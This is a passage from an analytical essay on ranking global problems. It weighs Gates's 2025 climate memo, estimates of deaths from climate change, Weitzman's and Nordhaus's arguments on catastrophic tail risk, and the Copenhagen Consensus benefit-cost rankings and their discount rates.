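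Gates's claim that humanity will survive climate change is a reply to people who think climate change must come first whatever the figures. If humanity's survival isn't at stake, climate change has to be ranked against other problems on the same terms, though it may still rank above them. Malaria, poverty and drugs won't end humanity either, so lowering the priority of every survivable problem would leave their order unchanged. Someone who gives extinction special weight because of all the people who might live in future could use it to separate climate change from these problems, but would need a probability of extinction, which Gates didn't give.

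Gates also mixed two rules for setting priorities. He wrote that the world should deal with climate change, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause", which ranks problems by size and would give climate change a steady share of the money. He then asked that every climate project be judged by how cheaply it saves and improves lives. This second rule directs money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good, so climate change might get no aid until every cheap vaccine had a funder.

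### Did anybody predict extinction?

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy, called the survival claim a straw man at a press briefing a week later. According to the transcript in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), she said she had never seen a scientific paper that predicted human extinction from climate change in this century "or even a couple of centuries to come". She said scientists do warn that suffering grows with each tenth of a degree of warming.

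Noor (2025), in *Scientists criticize 'straw man' arguments in Bill Gates climate memo*, quoted Hayhoe's remark without its time limit. Trembath rebutted this shortened version in *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things*, where he defended Gates on behalf of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technology and economic growth as answers to environmental problems. He cited *Climate Endgame* as a paper in a leading journal that raises the possibility of extinction. In that paper, Kemp and colleagues ask whether warming could lead to "eventual human extinction" and call for research, but they don't predict extinction or give a date, so they don't contradict Hayhoe's full remark.

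Trembath's point about politics was better supported. President Biden called climate change "the ultimate threat to humanity" in 2023, and the UN secretary-general has called it an "existential threat". Gates was answering a view that politicians and activists do express, though few climate scientists hold it. Hausfather (2025), a climate scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, accepts in *On the Gates climate memo* that some people use the word "existential" too freely. But he thinks extinction is a ridiculous standard, because almost nothing meets it except a giant asteroid or, possibly, an all-out nuclear war, and people rightly worry about famine and poverty even though neither meets it.

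Other critics objected to different parts of the memo. McDermott (2025), in *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, collected several replies:

- Kristie Ebi, a public health scientist who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, agreed that climate talks should concentrate on health and well-being. She objected that Gates imagines a world in which clean technology spreads faster and nothing else changes.
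- The economist Jeffrey Sachs called the memo "pointless, vague, unhelpful and confusing", and said the world could easily afford both goals if governments restrained the oil lobby.
- Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, asked what would happen to the natural world if policy looked only at human welfare.

Ebi's objection is the most damaging of these because Gates's forecast that poverty and disease will remain the larger threats depends on emissions falling roughly as he expects. Sachs may be right about what the world could afford, but a health official whose budget has just shrunk by a quarter can't spend money that governments didn't provide.

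President Trump, meanwhile, announced that Gates had admitted being "completely WRONG" about climate change. Gates called this a "gigantic misreading".

### Whether the budgets compete

Hausfather disagreed with Gates mainly about money. The world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, nearly all of it in middle-income and rich countries that were building their own power stations and grids or buying electric cars. He argued that if the United States cancelled its solar panel subsidies, it wouldn't send the savings to African clinics. He accepted that in the poorest countries, which emit very little, adaptation should come well ahead of cutting emissions.

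Trembath replied that the trade-offs are real and easy to find. He cited a 2023 analysis by the charity CARE International, which found that most of the public climate finance rich countries report is taken from their development aid. He also argued that Democrats in Congress chose clean energy over an expanded child tax credit in 2022. His own institute had lost a large grant from Breakthrough Energy, Gates's climate organisation, when Gates cut its philanthropy. Gates apparently did so in part to free up money to replace cancelled American aid, and Trembath thought the decision was fair.

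Each man is right about the money he describes. Foreign aid spent on a solar farm in Malawi can't also buy vaccines there, but the money a German household spends on a heat pump was never going to Malawi. Gates has a good case about aid, but his complaint about the climate movement's emissions targets is mostly about domestic spending in rich and middle-income countries, to which his argument hardly applies.

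### What is known about climate deaths

Whether poverty and disease are larger threats than climate change depends on how many people climate change kills. Heat deaths are the best-measured part of that toll. The 2025 Lancet Countdown put them at an average of 546,000 a year from 2012 to 2021, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. That figure includes deaths that would have occurred without global warming.

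To work out how many heat deaths are due to warming, researchers first estimate how deaths in a city rise with temperature. They apply that curve to recorded temperatures, and then to the temperatures that climate models give for a world without human emissions. The difference is the number of deaths due to warming. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (2026) applies this method to 854 cities and estimates 430,365 heat deaths over the summers from 2000 to 2025. Warming caused just over half of them, and its share rose from 39% in 2000 to 68% in 2025.

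A similar study in 2021, by Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues, covered 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37% of heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 to warming. If that share held worldwide, about 200,000 of the 546,000 annual heat deaths would be due to climate change. That is slightly more than the 172,500 direct deaths from drugs and less than half of UNODC's total for drugs. Applying Europe's 2025 share instead would give about 370,000. Both figures are rough because data are thinnest in Africa and South Asia, where many of the people most exposed to heat live.

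Gates wrote that heat deaths have been falling for some time because more people can afford air conditioning. But the Lancet Countdown found that the death rate from heat has risen 23% since the 1990s, and the WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) reports that these deaths are now increasing faster than a decade ago. A day at 38°C may well be less deadly than it used to be, but there are more such days and more old people exposed to them. Gates was right that cold kills many more people than heat, and that warming will prevent some deaths from cold. He also accepted that warming will probably increase deaths overall, mostly in developing countries.

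Projections include some indirect deaths. In 2014 the WHO projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from child undernutrition (95,000), malaria (60,000), diarrhoea (48,000) and heat among older people (38,000). The projection left out war, migration, economic disruption and most of the effects of floods.

Hayhoe's best-known reply to Gates, in Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate*, was that climate change is not a separate bucket alongside other problems but "the hole in every bucket", because it makes hunger, disease and poverty worse. Gates puts deaths from poverty-related illness at about 8 million a year. On the WHO's projection, climate change would account for about 3% of that by mid-century. The effect is real, but it is too small at present to support her claim that nobody can solve the other problems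 without first dealing with climate change, and child deaths have fallen by more than half since 1990 while the planet warmed.

Later in the century, climate deaths depend much more on emissions. Gates cited the Climate Impact Lab, a group of American economists and climate scientists, for the finding that economic growth will cut projected climate deaths by more than half. The lab's study, by Tamma Carleton and colleagues, assumed very high emissions. It projected that by 2100 warming would add about 220 deaths a year per 100,000 people if nobody got richer or adapted, about 100 if incomes grew, and 73 if people also adapted to the heat. In a world of 10 billion people, even 73 per 100,000 is over 7 million deaths a year, close to the 8 million that Gates attributes to poverty now. Emissions and deaths will probably both be much lower than in this scenario. But Gates's claim that climate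 change won't become the biggest threat to the poor then depends on the success of policies that cut emissions, as well as on growth.

### The mortality cost of carbon

In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler proposed a measure that allows a direct comparison with vaccines. His "mortality cost of carbon" is the number of deaths that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes. He took a standard model of the economy and climate, added a curve linking temperature to deaths, ran the model with and without a small amount of extra emissions in 2020, and counted the difference in deaths up to 2100. His central estimate was one death for every 4,434 tonnes. The low end of his range was below zero, meaning that an extra tonne might save lives by preventing deaths from cold. His central scenario reached 4.1°C of warming by 2100, more than most forecasters now expect, and each tonne would probably do less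 harm in a cooler scenario.

Gates told reporters that a project that spends several million dollars of aid to avoid 10,000 tonnes of emissions "just doesn't make the cut". By Bressler's central estimate, 10,000 tonnes cause 2.3 deaths. At $3 million, the project would spend $1.3 million per death prevented, more than a thousand times what Gavi spends. To match Gavi, it would have to avoid emissions for about 26 cents a tonne.

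Bressler counted only deaths from temperature and stopped at 2100. He left out famine, infectious disease, floods and war, as well as air pollution from burning the same fuels. That pollution kills millions of people a year, and Gates doesn't mention it, as journalists and scientists at the briefing complained. Still, including everything Bressler omitted would have to raise his figure a thousandfold to change the result for aid. But $1.3 million to prevent a death is a bargain by American regulators' standards, so a project that is a poor use of aid can still be a good use of a rich country's domestic budget.

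### A retracted damage study

Economic damage is harder to estimate than deaths, and one prominent estimate has not held up. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany published a study in *Nature* predicting that climate change would cut average world income by 19% by 2049. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the network of central banks that works on climate risk had only just added the study's estimates to its scenarios when critics challenged the study.

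One group of critics found that faulty data from a single country, Uzbekistan, had inflated the results. Another found that the researchers had understated their uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the three withdrew the paper that December and planned to resubmit it (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. Their revised estimate for 2049 was about 17%, close to the original but with a wider range.

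Gates didn't use the study in his memo, and none of the death estimates above depend on it. The retraction is a reason to distrust any single figure for lost income, and especially the precision of forecasts that use past weather to predict economic growth decades ahead.

### How hot it might get

Gates expected warming of 2°C to 3°C above the 1850 level by the end of the century, which is close to the usual central forecasts. Hausfather estimates about 2.7°C under current policies, down from around 3.5°C a decade ago. The UN Environment Programme's November 2025 report projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries keep their pledges.

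The forecasts could be wrong even if everybody knew future emissions exactly. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is uncertain, and so is the amount of carbon that forests and oceans will keep absorbing. Hausfather warns that a world expected to warm by 2.7°C could instead warm by 3.7°C or even more than 4°C. RAND later estimated a probability for the 4°C threshold. Nobody will know the sensitivity precisely until it is too late to choose a different path. He therefore regards cutting emissions as a hedge, and thinks the uncertainty justifies larger cuts than the central forecast alone would.

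Worland (2025), in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo*, made the related criticism that Gates doesn't discuss tipping points, the thresholds beyond which changes become irreversible, or the less likely but much worse outcomes. Gates did write that the world would have to cut the cost of clean technology faster if warming proved worse than the models predict, which is a reasonable plan if the worse warming is detected early enough to act on.

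### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the most ambitious argument for giving extra weight to unlikely climate disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that a small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation, even when the disaster lies centuries ahead.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the standard formula, the value of a little more consumption to someone who consumes *C* is *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to somebody whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level. If *y* is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, this value becomes *e*^(−η*y*), which grows exponentially as consumption collapses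 and *y* falls towards minus infinity. Leaving aside any discount for time, the expected value of one extra unit of consumption in the future is

*E*[*M*] = ∫ *e*^(−η*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*,

where *f*(*y*) is the probability density of each outcome.

If *f* is a bell curve whose spread is known, its tail shrinks faster than the exponential grows, and the total is finite. But researchers have to estimate the spread of climate outcomes from limited data, and averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. This looks almost the same in the middle, but its tail shrinks only as a power of *y*. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite. Weitzman calls a tail "fat" if it shrinks more slowly than an exponential. Taken literally, his "dismal theorem" implies that society should sacrifice almost any amount today to have slightly more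 in the worst future, and no finite amount of data would change that.

Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He removed it by setting a floor under consumption, which he tied to a number λ for how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If λ is 100, for example, society would give up 1% of its consumption to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000. When η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a catastrophe of probability *q* works out at

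*x* = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ).

| Chance of catastrophe | Worth giving up if λ = 100 | Worth giving up if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Weitzman gave the 83% as an example. Studies of what people will pay for their own safety suggest that λ is about 100 for an individual life. He thought it should be much higher for civilisation, but nobody knows how much higher, and the table shows how strongly the answer depends on it. In practice, the theorem means that adding a floor replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number comes mostly from a guess about λ and *q*.

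Weitzman averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. After allowing for extra greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost and similar sources, he assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, examined the theorem's assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected that the standard formula makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

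He also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to make the expected value infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of a collapse in consumption follows a power law with exponent *k*, where a lower *k* means a fatter tail. The expected value stays finite as long as *k* + 1 is greater than η. To estimate *k*, he collected the falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them due to wars. Most of his estimates were between 2.3 and 4.2. With *k* = 3, the expected value would be infinite only if η were at least 4, and Weitzman had used 2.

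Nordhaus then disputed Weitzman's temperature figures. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of several studies, which is correct only if they all use the same data. When studies are at least partly independent, combining them narrows the range. In Nordhaus's example, with one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000, Weitzman's method gives a figure about 18 times too large. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C, which rules out an infinite loss. The data give an upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the historical link between the two overstates how much the gas warms the planet.

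Nordhaus concluded that "no loaded gun" had turned up, though he still thought analysts should take tail events seriously. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he found no universal rule for when benefit-cost analysis applies.

Nordhaus was right that the infinity comes from assumptions nobody needs to accept. His evidence on output is less convincing, because a country that loses half its income to civil war can still trade, receive aid and send refugees abroad, which a whole planet can't do. A ceiling of 12°C would still allow most of what Weitzman feared. In his later defence, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular mathematics.

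Those ideas hold up without infinite losses. Quiggin (2017) left out fat tails and every outcome with a probability of 1% or less, and still found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the upper part of the range for climate sensitivity. That tail now looks thinner than it did in 2009. Weitzman had a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a best estimate of 3°C and put the chance of more than 5°C at roughly 5%. The tail still justifies more spending than the central forecast alone would.

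The theorem doesn't settle how climate change ranks against nuclear war. Weitzman listed nuclear proliferation among half a dozen possible catastrophes and said he felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change. But he argued this only for genetically modified crops and asteroids, whose risks scientists can bound fairly well. The probability and death toll of a nuclear war are at least as uncertain as climate sensitivity, so the theorem applies just as much to nuclear war.

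### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Weitzman's calculations treat a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, without describing how it would happen. Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study how it could happen. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, "global decimation" as the loss of at least 10% of the world's people, and global catastrophe as the loss of 25%, both with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They acknowledged that these thresholds are partly arbitrary.

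They expected most deaths to come from famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne disease, with each making the others worse. They cited a study that found the annual chance of maize losses above 10% in the four largest producing regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They also estimated that around 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. They noted that global trade can cushion a local failure but can also spread it, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis.

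The strongest evidence of neglect in "Climate Endgame" is that IPCC reports give less space to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood warrants. Only 9% of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed extreme or systemic effects in any depth. But "Climate Endgame" gives no probability for any of the catastrophes it describes, so nobody can use it to calculate expected harm or to rank climate change against other problems.

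Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that overstating catastrophic risks is also a mistake. They argued that climate research already relies heavily on emissions scenarios that have become implausible. The estimate of 2 billion people is an example, because it combines high emissions with rapid population growth. Both sides can be right, since researchers may run too many studies on extreme emissions and still too few on what 3°C or 4°C of warming would do to food supplies and governments. If the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, even moderate emissions could cause that much warming.

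Kemp and colleagues also raised the possibility that climate change could leave societies unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war, even if they could manage the warming in normal times. A world with failing harvests and smaller food reserves would be more exposed to the famine that could follow such a war. Part of the harm from a nuclear war in 2080 would then be due to today's emissions, and scoring climate change and nuclear war separately would leave out this link.

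## The Copenhagen Consensus: ranking by benefit per dollar

Gates wanted every climate project judged against the others by how cheaply it saves and improves lives. Economists had made this kind of comparison two decades earlier, in a project called the Copenhagen Consensus. Its founder, the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, was already well known for his book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* and for opposing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The project has run several rounds since, and Gates's foundation funded the 2023 round.

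### Fifty billion dollars

In May 2004 eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, met in Copenhagen for five days to decide how they would spend an imaginary extra $50 billion on improving the world, mainly for people in poor countries. According to The Economist, which co-sponsored the project, the panel had cut a long list of problems from UN agencies down to ten, including climate change, communicable diseases, civil conflicts and education. A specialist in each field wrote a paper that proposed solutions and estimated their costs and benefits, and two other specialists wrote critiques. The panel questioned the writers, and then each member ranked the proposals. A proposal's final place was the median of its ranks. The panel ranked only 17 of the 38 proposals because it thought it had too little information about the rest.

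The Copenhagen Consensus panel ranked HIV prevention first. According to the official announcement, *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004), spending $27 billion would prevent about 28 million infections by 2010, at under $1,000 each, with benefits almost forty times the cost. The panel allocated $12 billion to vitamins and minerals for malnourished people and $13 billion to malaria control, which took it slightly over budget. It also recommended free trade, which would cost governments very little. It ranked three climate proposals 15th, 16th and 17th: a carbon tax at the level economic modelling suggested was best, the Kyoto Protocol, and a higher "value-at-risk" carbon tax meant to guard against severe warming. The panel rated all three "bad", meaning it thought their costs exceeded their benefits.

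### Solutions, not problems

The panel ranked solutions, so a severe problem with no affordable solution could rank below a small problem with a cheap one. The project's 2004 announcement blurred the distinction between problems and solutions by reporting that the panel had decided HIV/AIDS, hunger, free trade and malaria were "the world's most urgent problems", although free trade was one of the solutions.

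The difference is clearer in the next round's results, in the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008). Research into low-carbon energy ranked 14th out of 30 and cutting emissions ranked last, though both were responses to climate change. HIV prevention fell from 1st to 19th, which Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently*, an account from inside the panel, attributed to progress since 2004. The epidemic was far from over, but an additional dollar would do less good than in 2004.

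Someone who wants to do the most good with a fixed sum should start with the project that has the highest benefit-cost ratio and work down until the money runs out. The Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively* points out that some projects whose benefits exceed their costs will then get nothing. In 2008 the imaginary budget was $75 billion over four years, or $18.75 billion a year. It covered the first twelve proposals and less than half of the thirteenth, tuberculosis treatment, so energy research narrowly missed being funded.

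### How to calculate the ratio

The calculation starts with an estimate of a policy's effects, such as the number of deaths it would prevent. To compare those deaths with costs, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $9.87 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $98,700 to prevent an average of one death.

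Lomborg (2023), in *Save 4.2 Million Lives and Generate $1.1 Trillion in Economic Benefits*, values a life in the poorer half of the world in 2020 at 54 times the average income per person. Dividing that value by 34.1 years, half of life expectancy, gives $2,893 for one year of life. A programme that cost $1 million and immediately saved 1,000 years of life would have a benefit-cost ratio of about 2.9.

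Earlier rounds used other values. The 2004 panel preferred $100,000 for a life, and the 2012 round valued a DALY at either $1,000 or $5,000. Lomborg (2013), in *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place*, answered the objection that it is wrong to price a life by arguing that governments already do so when they set speed limits, since they trade deaths against travel time. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show which price is right. A higher price would raise the ratios of all life-saving projects roughly in proportion, so it would barely change their order. It would matter more when the panel compared malaria control with free trade, whose benefits are mostly money.

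Economists then discount future costs and benefits. With a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. One reason is that money invested now would grow in the meantime. Another is that people in future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The benefit-cost ratio is the sum of all the discounted benefits divided by the sum of all the discounted costs.

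Discounting hardly changes the estimated benefit of a malaria net that saves a child next year, but it can determine whether a climate policy appears worth its cost. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion now and prevents $100 billion of climate damage in 80 years. The table uses discount rates from different Copenhagen Consensus papers.

| Discount rate | Where it was used | Value today of $100 billion in 80 years | Benefit-cost ratio |
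|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Climate paper, 2004 | $30.4 billion | 3.0 |
| 3% | Lower rate, 2012 | $9.4 billion | 0.9 |
| 5% | Malnutrition paper, 2004 | $2.0 billion | 0.2 |
| 6% | Main rate, 2012 | $0.9 billion | 0.09 |
| 8% | All papers, 2023 | $0.2 billion | 0.02 |

Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the value of the same benefit to a fifteenth. The policy passes the test at any rate below about 2.9%.

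### Why the climate paper used 1.5%

The economist William Cline wrote the 2004 climate paper, which appears in Lomborg's collection *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004). He calculated his discount rate with a standard formula,

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (it is the same quantity as Weitzman's η), and *ρ* is the discount for a benefit simply because it comes later. Cline set *ρ* at zero, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had called such a discount "ethically indefensible". With growth of 1% and *θ* at 1.5, the rate is 1.5%. Nordhaus had used a *ρ* of 3% in his climate model, which gave a total of about 4%. At that rate, giving up $1 today is worthwhile only if it prevents about $2,500 of damage in 200 years.

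Cline's discount rate made strong action look worthwhile. Over three centuries, his preferred carbon tax would cost $128 trillion in present value and prevent $271 trillion of damage, a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1. He put the ratio for the Kyoto Protocol at 1.77.

Robert Mendelsohn, one of the two critics, thought the discount rate was "artificially low", according to a summary from Cambridge University Press. He also thought future generations should pay for the damage their own emissions cause. But part of the damage in 2100 will come from emissions in 2004. Some economists argue instead that society should invest the money and leave its descendants rich enough to bear the damage. Cline replied that such investments last 10 to 15 years and that nobody would keep a compensation fund going for two centuries.

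The Economist reported that the panel tried to allow for the different discount rates and preferred Mendelsohn's plan for a tax of about $2 a tonne, rising later, to Cline's $150. The panel had reason to want a common rate, because discounting climate benefits at 1.5% and nutrition benefits at 5% favours climate policy. But even at Cline's own rate, cutting emissions had a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1, compared with nearly 40 for HIV prevention. Whether cutting emissions is a good investment therefore depends on the discount rate, but HIV prevention was a much better one in either case.

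### Climate policy in later rounds

| Round | Budget | First place | Climate proposals | Tobacco and alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 billion | HIV prevention | Two carbon taxes and Kyoto, 15th to 17th of 17 | None |
| 2008 | $75 billion | Vitamin A and zinc for children | Energy research 14th, research with emission cuts 29th, cuts alone 30th of 30 | Tobacco tax 28th |
| 2012 | $75 billion | Nutrition for preschool children | Geoengineering research 12th, energy research 17th of 30 | Tobacco tax 22nd |
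| 2023 | $41 billion a year | No order | None among 12 policies | Taxes and regulation within a chronic disease package |

The rules of the exercise could hold back climate policy, as the 2008 round shows. Yohe, Tol and colleagues (2008), in *The Challenge of Global Warming*, had to fit a century-long policy into a four-year budget. They assumed that the world would keep spending the same share of its income, about 0.05% a year, which came to $800 billion in present value. In their main version, only industrial countries cut emissions, and they had to meet a target every year. World emissions in 2100 were 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 67 billion without a policy. When every country took part and could choose the cheapest time to act, the same $800 billion cut emissions in 2100 to 20 billion tonnes.

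Emission cuts alone failed the benefit-cost test, and Yohe's team blamed this design for the result. Their preferred mix of emission cuts, energy research and health measures had a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7. The panel left this mix out of the ranking because nearly every other proposal already included some adaptation to climate change. It preferred the economist Chris Green's plan for energy research alone, which had a ratio of perhaps 11.

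After a public quarrel, Lomborg and Yohe set out their disagreement over this choice in *It's not about us* (2008). Lomborg argued that everyone, including China and India, would switch to clean energy once research had made it cheaper than fossil fuels. Yohe's team thought research would lose much of its value without a carbon price, since nobody has a commercial reason to capture carbon that they can release for free. Both had a point, because solar power has since become cheap enough to spread without a carbon price in many countries, but its price fell largely because governments subsidised mass production, and carbon capture still depends on public support.

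A round in 2009 dealt only with climate change, and its panel favoured research into reflecting sunlight away from the earth, green technology and carbon storage, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center. Emission cuts were missing from the list produced by the full round in 2012, and Hagen (2012), in *Copenhagen Consensus 2012*, mistakenly took this to mean that they had dropped below last place. Tol explained that the panel hadn't ranked them, because their scale made them impossible to compare with the other projects. His own estimates suggested that the level of a carbon tax mattered most. A tax of about $1.80 a tonne would bring benefits of $1.50 to $52 for each dollar of cost, while a tax of $250 would bring only 2 to 67 cents.

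### *Best Things First*

The 2023 programme, which Lomborg presented in his book *Best Things First*, dropped the ranked list. It selected twelve policies that would return at least $15 for every dollar spent in the poorer half of the world. They include tuberculosis treatment, care for mothers and newborns, malaria nets, vaccination, better teaching, farm research and freer trade. Together they would cost an average of $41 billion a year until 2030, about $6 billion of it in people's time. Lomborg estimates that they would save 4.2 million lives a year and raise incomes by $1.1 trillion, with an average return of $52 per dollar.

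None of the twelve is a climate policy, and the discount rate makes it almost impossible for emission cuts to qualify. At 8%, a policy whose benefits all arrived 80 years later would have to return about $7,000 for each dollar spent to reach a ratio of 15. Lomborg defends 8% on the grounds that governments outside the rich world and development banks use 8.9% on average, and that a common guideline sets the rate at twice the expected growth of income per person, which gives 7.8%. Both reasons make sense for a vaccine whose benefits arrive within a few decades. But the second assumes growth of 3.9% a year, which over 80 years would make people about 21 times richer, and few economists would count on that when judging a climate policy.

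Lomborg notes that a lower discount rate would raise all twelve ratios. It would raise the ratios of policies with distant benefits much more, so it could change which policies reach a ratio of 15.

### The budget and the panel

Jeffrey Sachs, who later attacked Gates's memo, made the best-known criticism of the first round in *Seeking a global solution*. He argued that its budget of $50 billion over five years, about 0.03% of rich countries' income, was so small that it favoured cheap, narrow schemes over large ones. Rich countries had already endorsed an aid target that would add $140 billion a year, fourteen times the annual amount. A broad expansion of basic health care ranked 13th despite a benefit-cost ratio of 3.9 and its main author's warning that HIV and malaria programmes would fail without stronger health services.

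Lomborg defends the budget as large enough to make a difference and small enough to force a choice. That works for projects a government can buy in any quantity, such as malaria nets. It works less well for a health or energy system, which may do little good until most of it is in place. The small budget also doesn't justify calling the climate proposals "bad", since a project can be unaffordable and still be worth more than it costs.

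Sachs also objected that the panel had no natural scientists or public health specialists and had only five days to judge the proposals. He suggested that with more time to study Mendelsohn's modest tax, the panel might have announced support for a carbon tax. *Copenhagen review* argued that the panellists leaned right, that those with known views on Kyoto opposed it, and that Lomborg had picked two vigorous opponents of Kyoto to criticise Cline.

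The Economist's reporter, who sat in on the private discussions, rejected the suspicion of rigging. Cline himself favoured Kyoto, the panel was unanimous, and a parallel forum of young people ranked climate change ninth of the ten problems. The magazine was a sponsor, so it was hardly neutral, but its account makes manipulation during the meeting unlikely. The complaint about selection remains, because people chosen for similar views can agree without pressure.

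### Who pays, and the worst cases

A benefit-cost ratio counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. By Cline's figures, industrial countries would pay the whole $94 trillion cost of Kyoto and get $55 trillion of the benefits, a ratio of 0.58 for them, while everyone else would get the other $111 trillion. Cline discounted the gains of future people because they would be richer. Applying the same reasoning between countries would strengthen the case for Kyoto by giving extra weight to the losses of poor people today. With *θ* at 1.5, a dollar would count about 32 times as much for somebody with a tenth of the income.

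Lomborg agrees that climate change will hurt the poorest most, but he thinks other spending helps them more. His argument is hard to fault when applied to an aid budget. It is weaker against the claim that countries which caused the damage owe something to those who suffer it, because what they owe doesn't depend on whether other spending would help more.

The panel also ranked last the one 2004 proposal that dealt directly with tail risk, the value-at-risk tax. For that proposal, Cline assumed a climate sensitivity of 9.3°C, the top of a 90% range from a 2001 study, to see what it would take to limit the damage. *Book review*, a reader's response to *Best Things First*, likewise suggested judging some policies as insurance against very bad outcomes. Lomborg comes closest to this with geoengineering research, which he described as potential low-cost insurance against global warming and which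 the 2012 panel wanted to fund with about $1 billion. But the research may show that geoengineering doesn't work or isn't safe, so funding it is a weak substitute for cutting emissions.

### Drugs and nuclear war

None of the four main rounds ranked or selected a proposal on illegal drugs or nuclear war. Tobacco control did better in 2023 than its earlier rankings suggest. The chronic disease package, which combines taxes and rules on tobacco, alcohol and salt with treatments such as blood pressure pills, would save 1.5 million lives a year, more than any of the other eleven policies. Its benefit-cost ratio of 23 allows for the loss to people who smoke or drink less than they would like.

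The project probably left out illegal drugs because of its scope. The Copenhagen Consensus Center explained that the 2004 round covered what rich countries spend on doing good abroad, and governments treat overdoses mainly as a domestic problem. Economists could easily have calculated benefit-cost ratios for hepatitis C tablets and overdose antidotes, since their prices and effects are known.

Wars fit the method less well. The 2004 panel ranked none of the proposals on civil conflict. In 2008 it ranked peacekeeping after civil wars 18th and refused to rank proposals against terrorism because the evidence was too thin. A 2012 paper found that preventing conflicts was the most cost-effective approach, but no proposal on armed conflict made the list of 30. Panel member Nancy Stokey told strategy+business that the 2004 exercise left out women's rights because members didn't know how to solve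 that kind of problem by distributing funds. Ending wars is missing from *Best Things First* for a similar reason, though a reader who reviewed the book doubted that cutting corruption or opening borders to trade would be any easier. A problem's absence therefore shows that the economists lacked a priced solution with good evidence or never looked for one, not that the problem is small.

A benefit-cost ratio for preventing nuclear war can be calculated if forecasts are accepted in place of evidence. Forecasts by the specialists in Williams and colleagues' 2024 study implied that funding a crisis communications network would cost about $40,000 per death prevented, and the superforecasters' forecasts implied $420,000. At Lomborg's value of $98,700 per life, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.2. These assume the smallest war in the study, with 10 million deaths. If such wars killed 200 million people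 on average, the ratios would be about 49 and 5. Discounting at 8% would roughly halve both, because the deaths prevented are spread over two decades. Only the specialists' ratio would still exceed Lomborg's threshold of 15.

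## Scale, neglectedness and tractability: how 80,000 Hours ranks world problems

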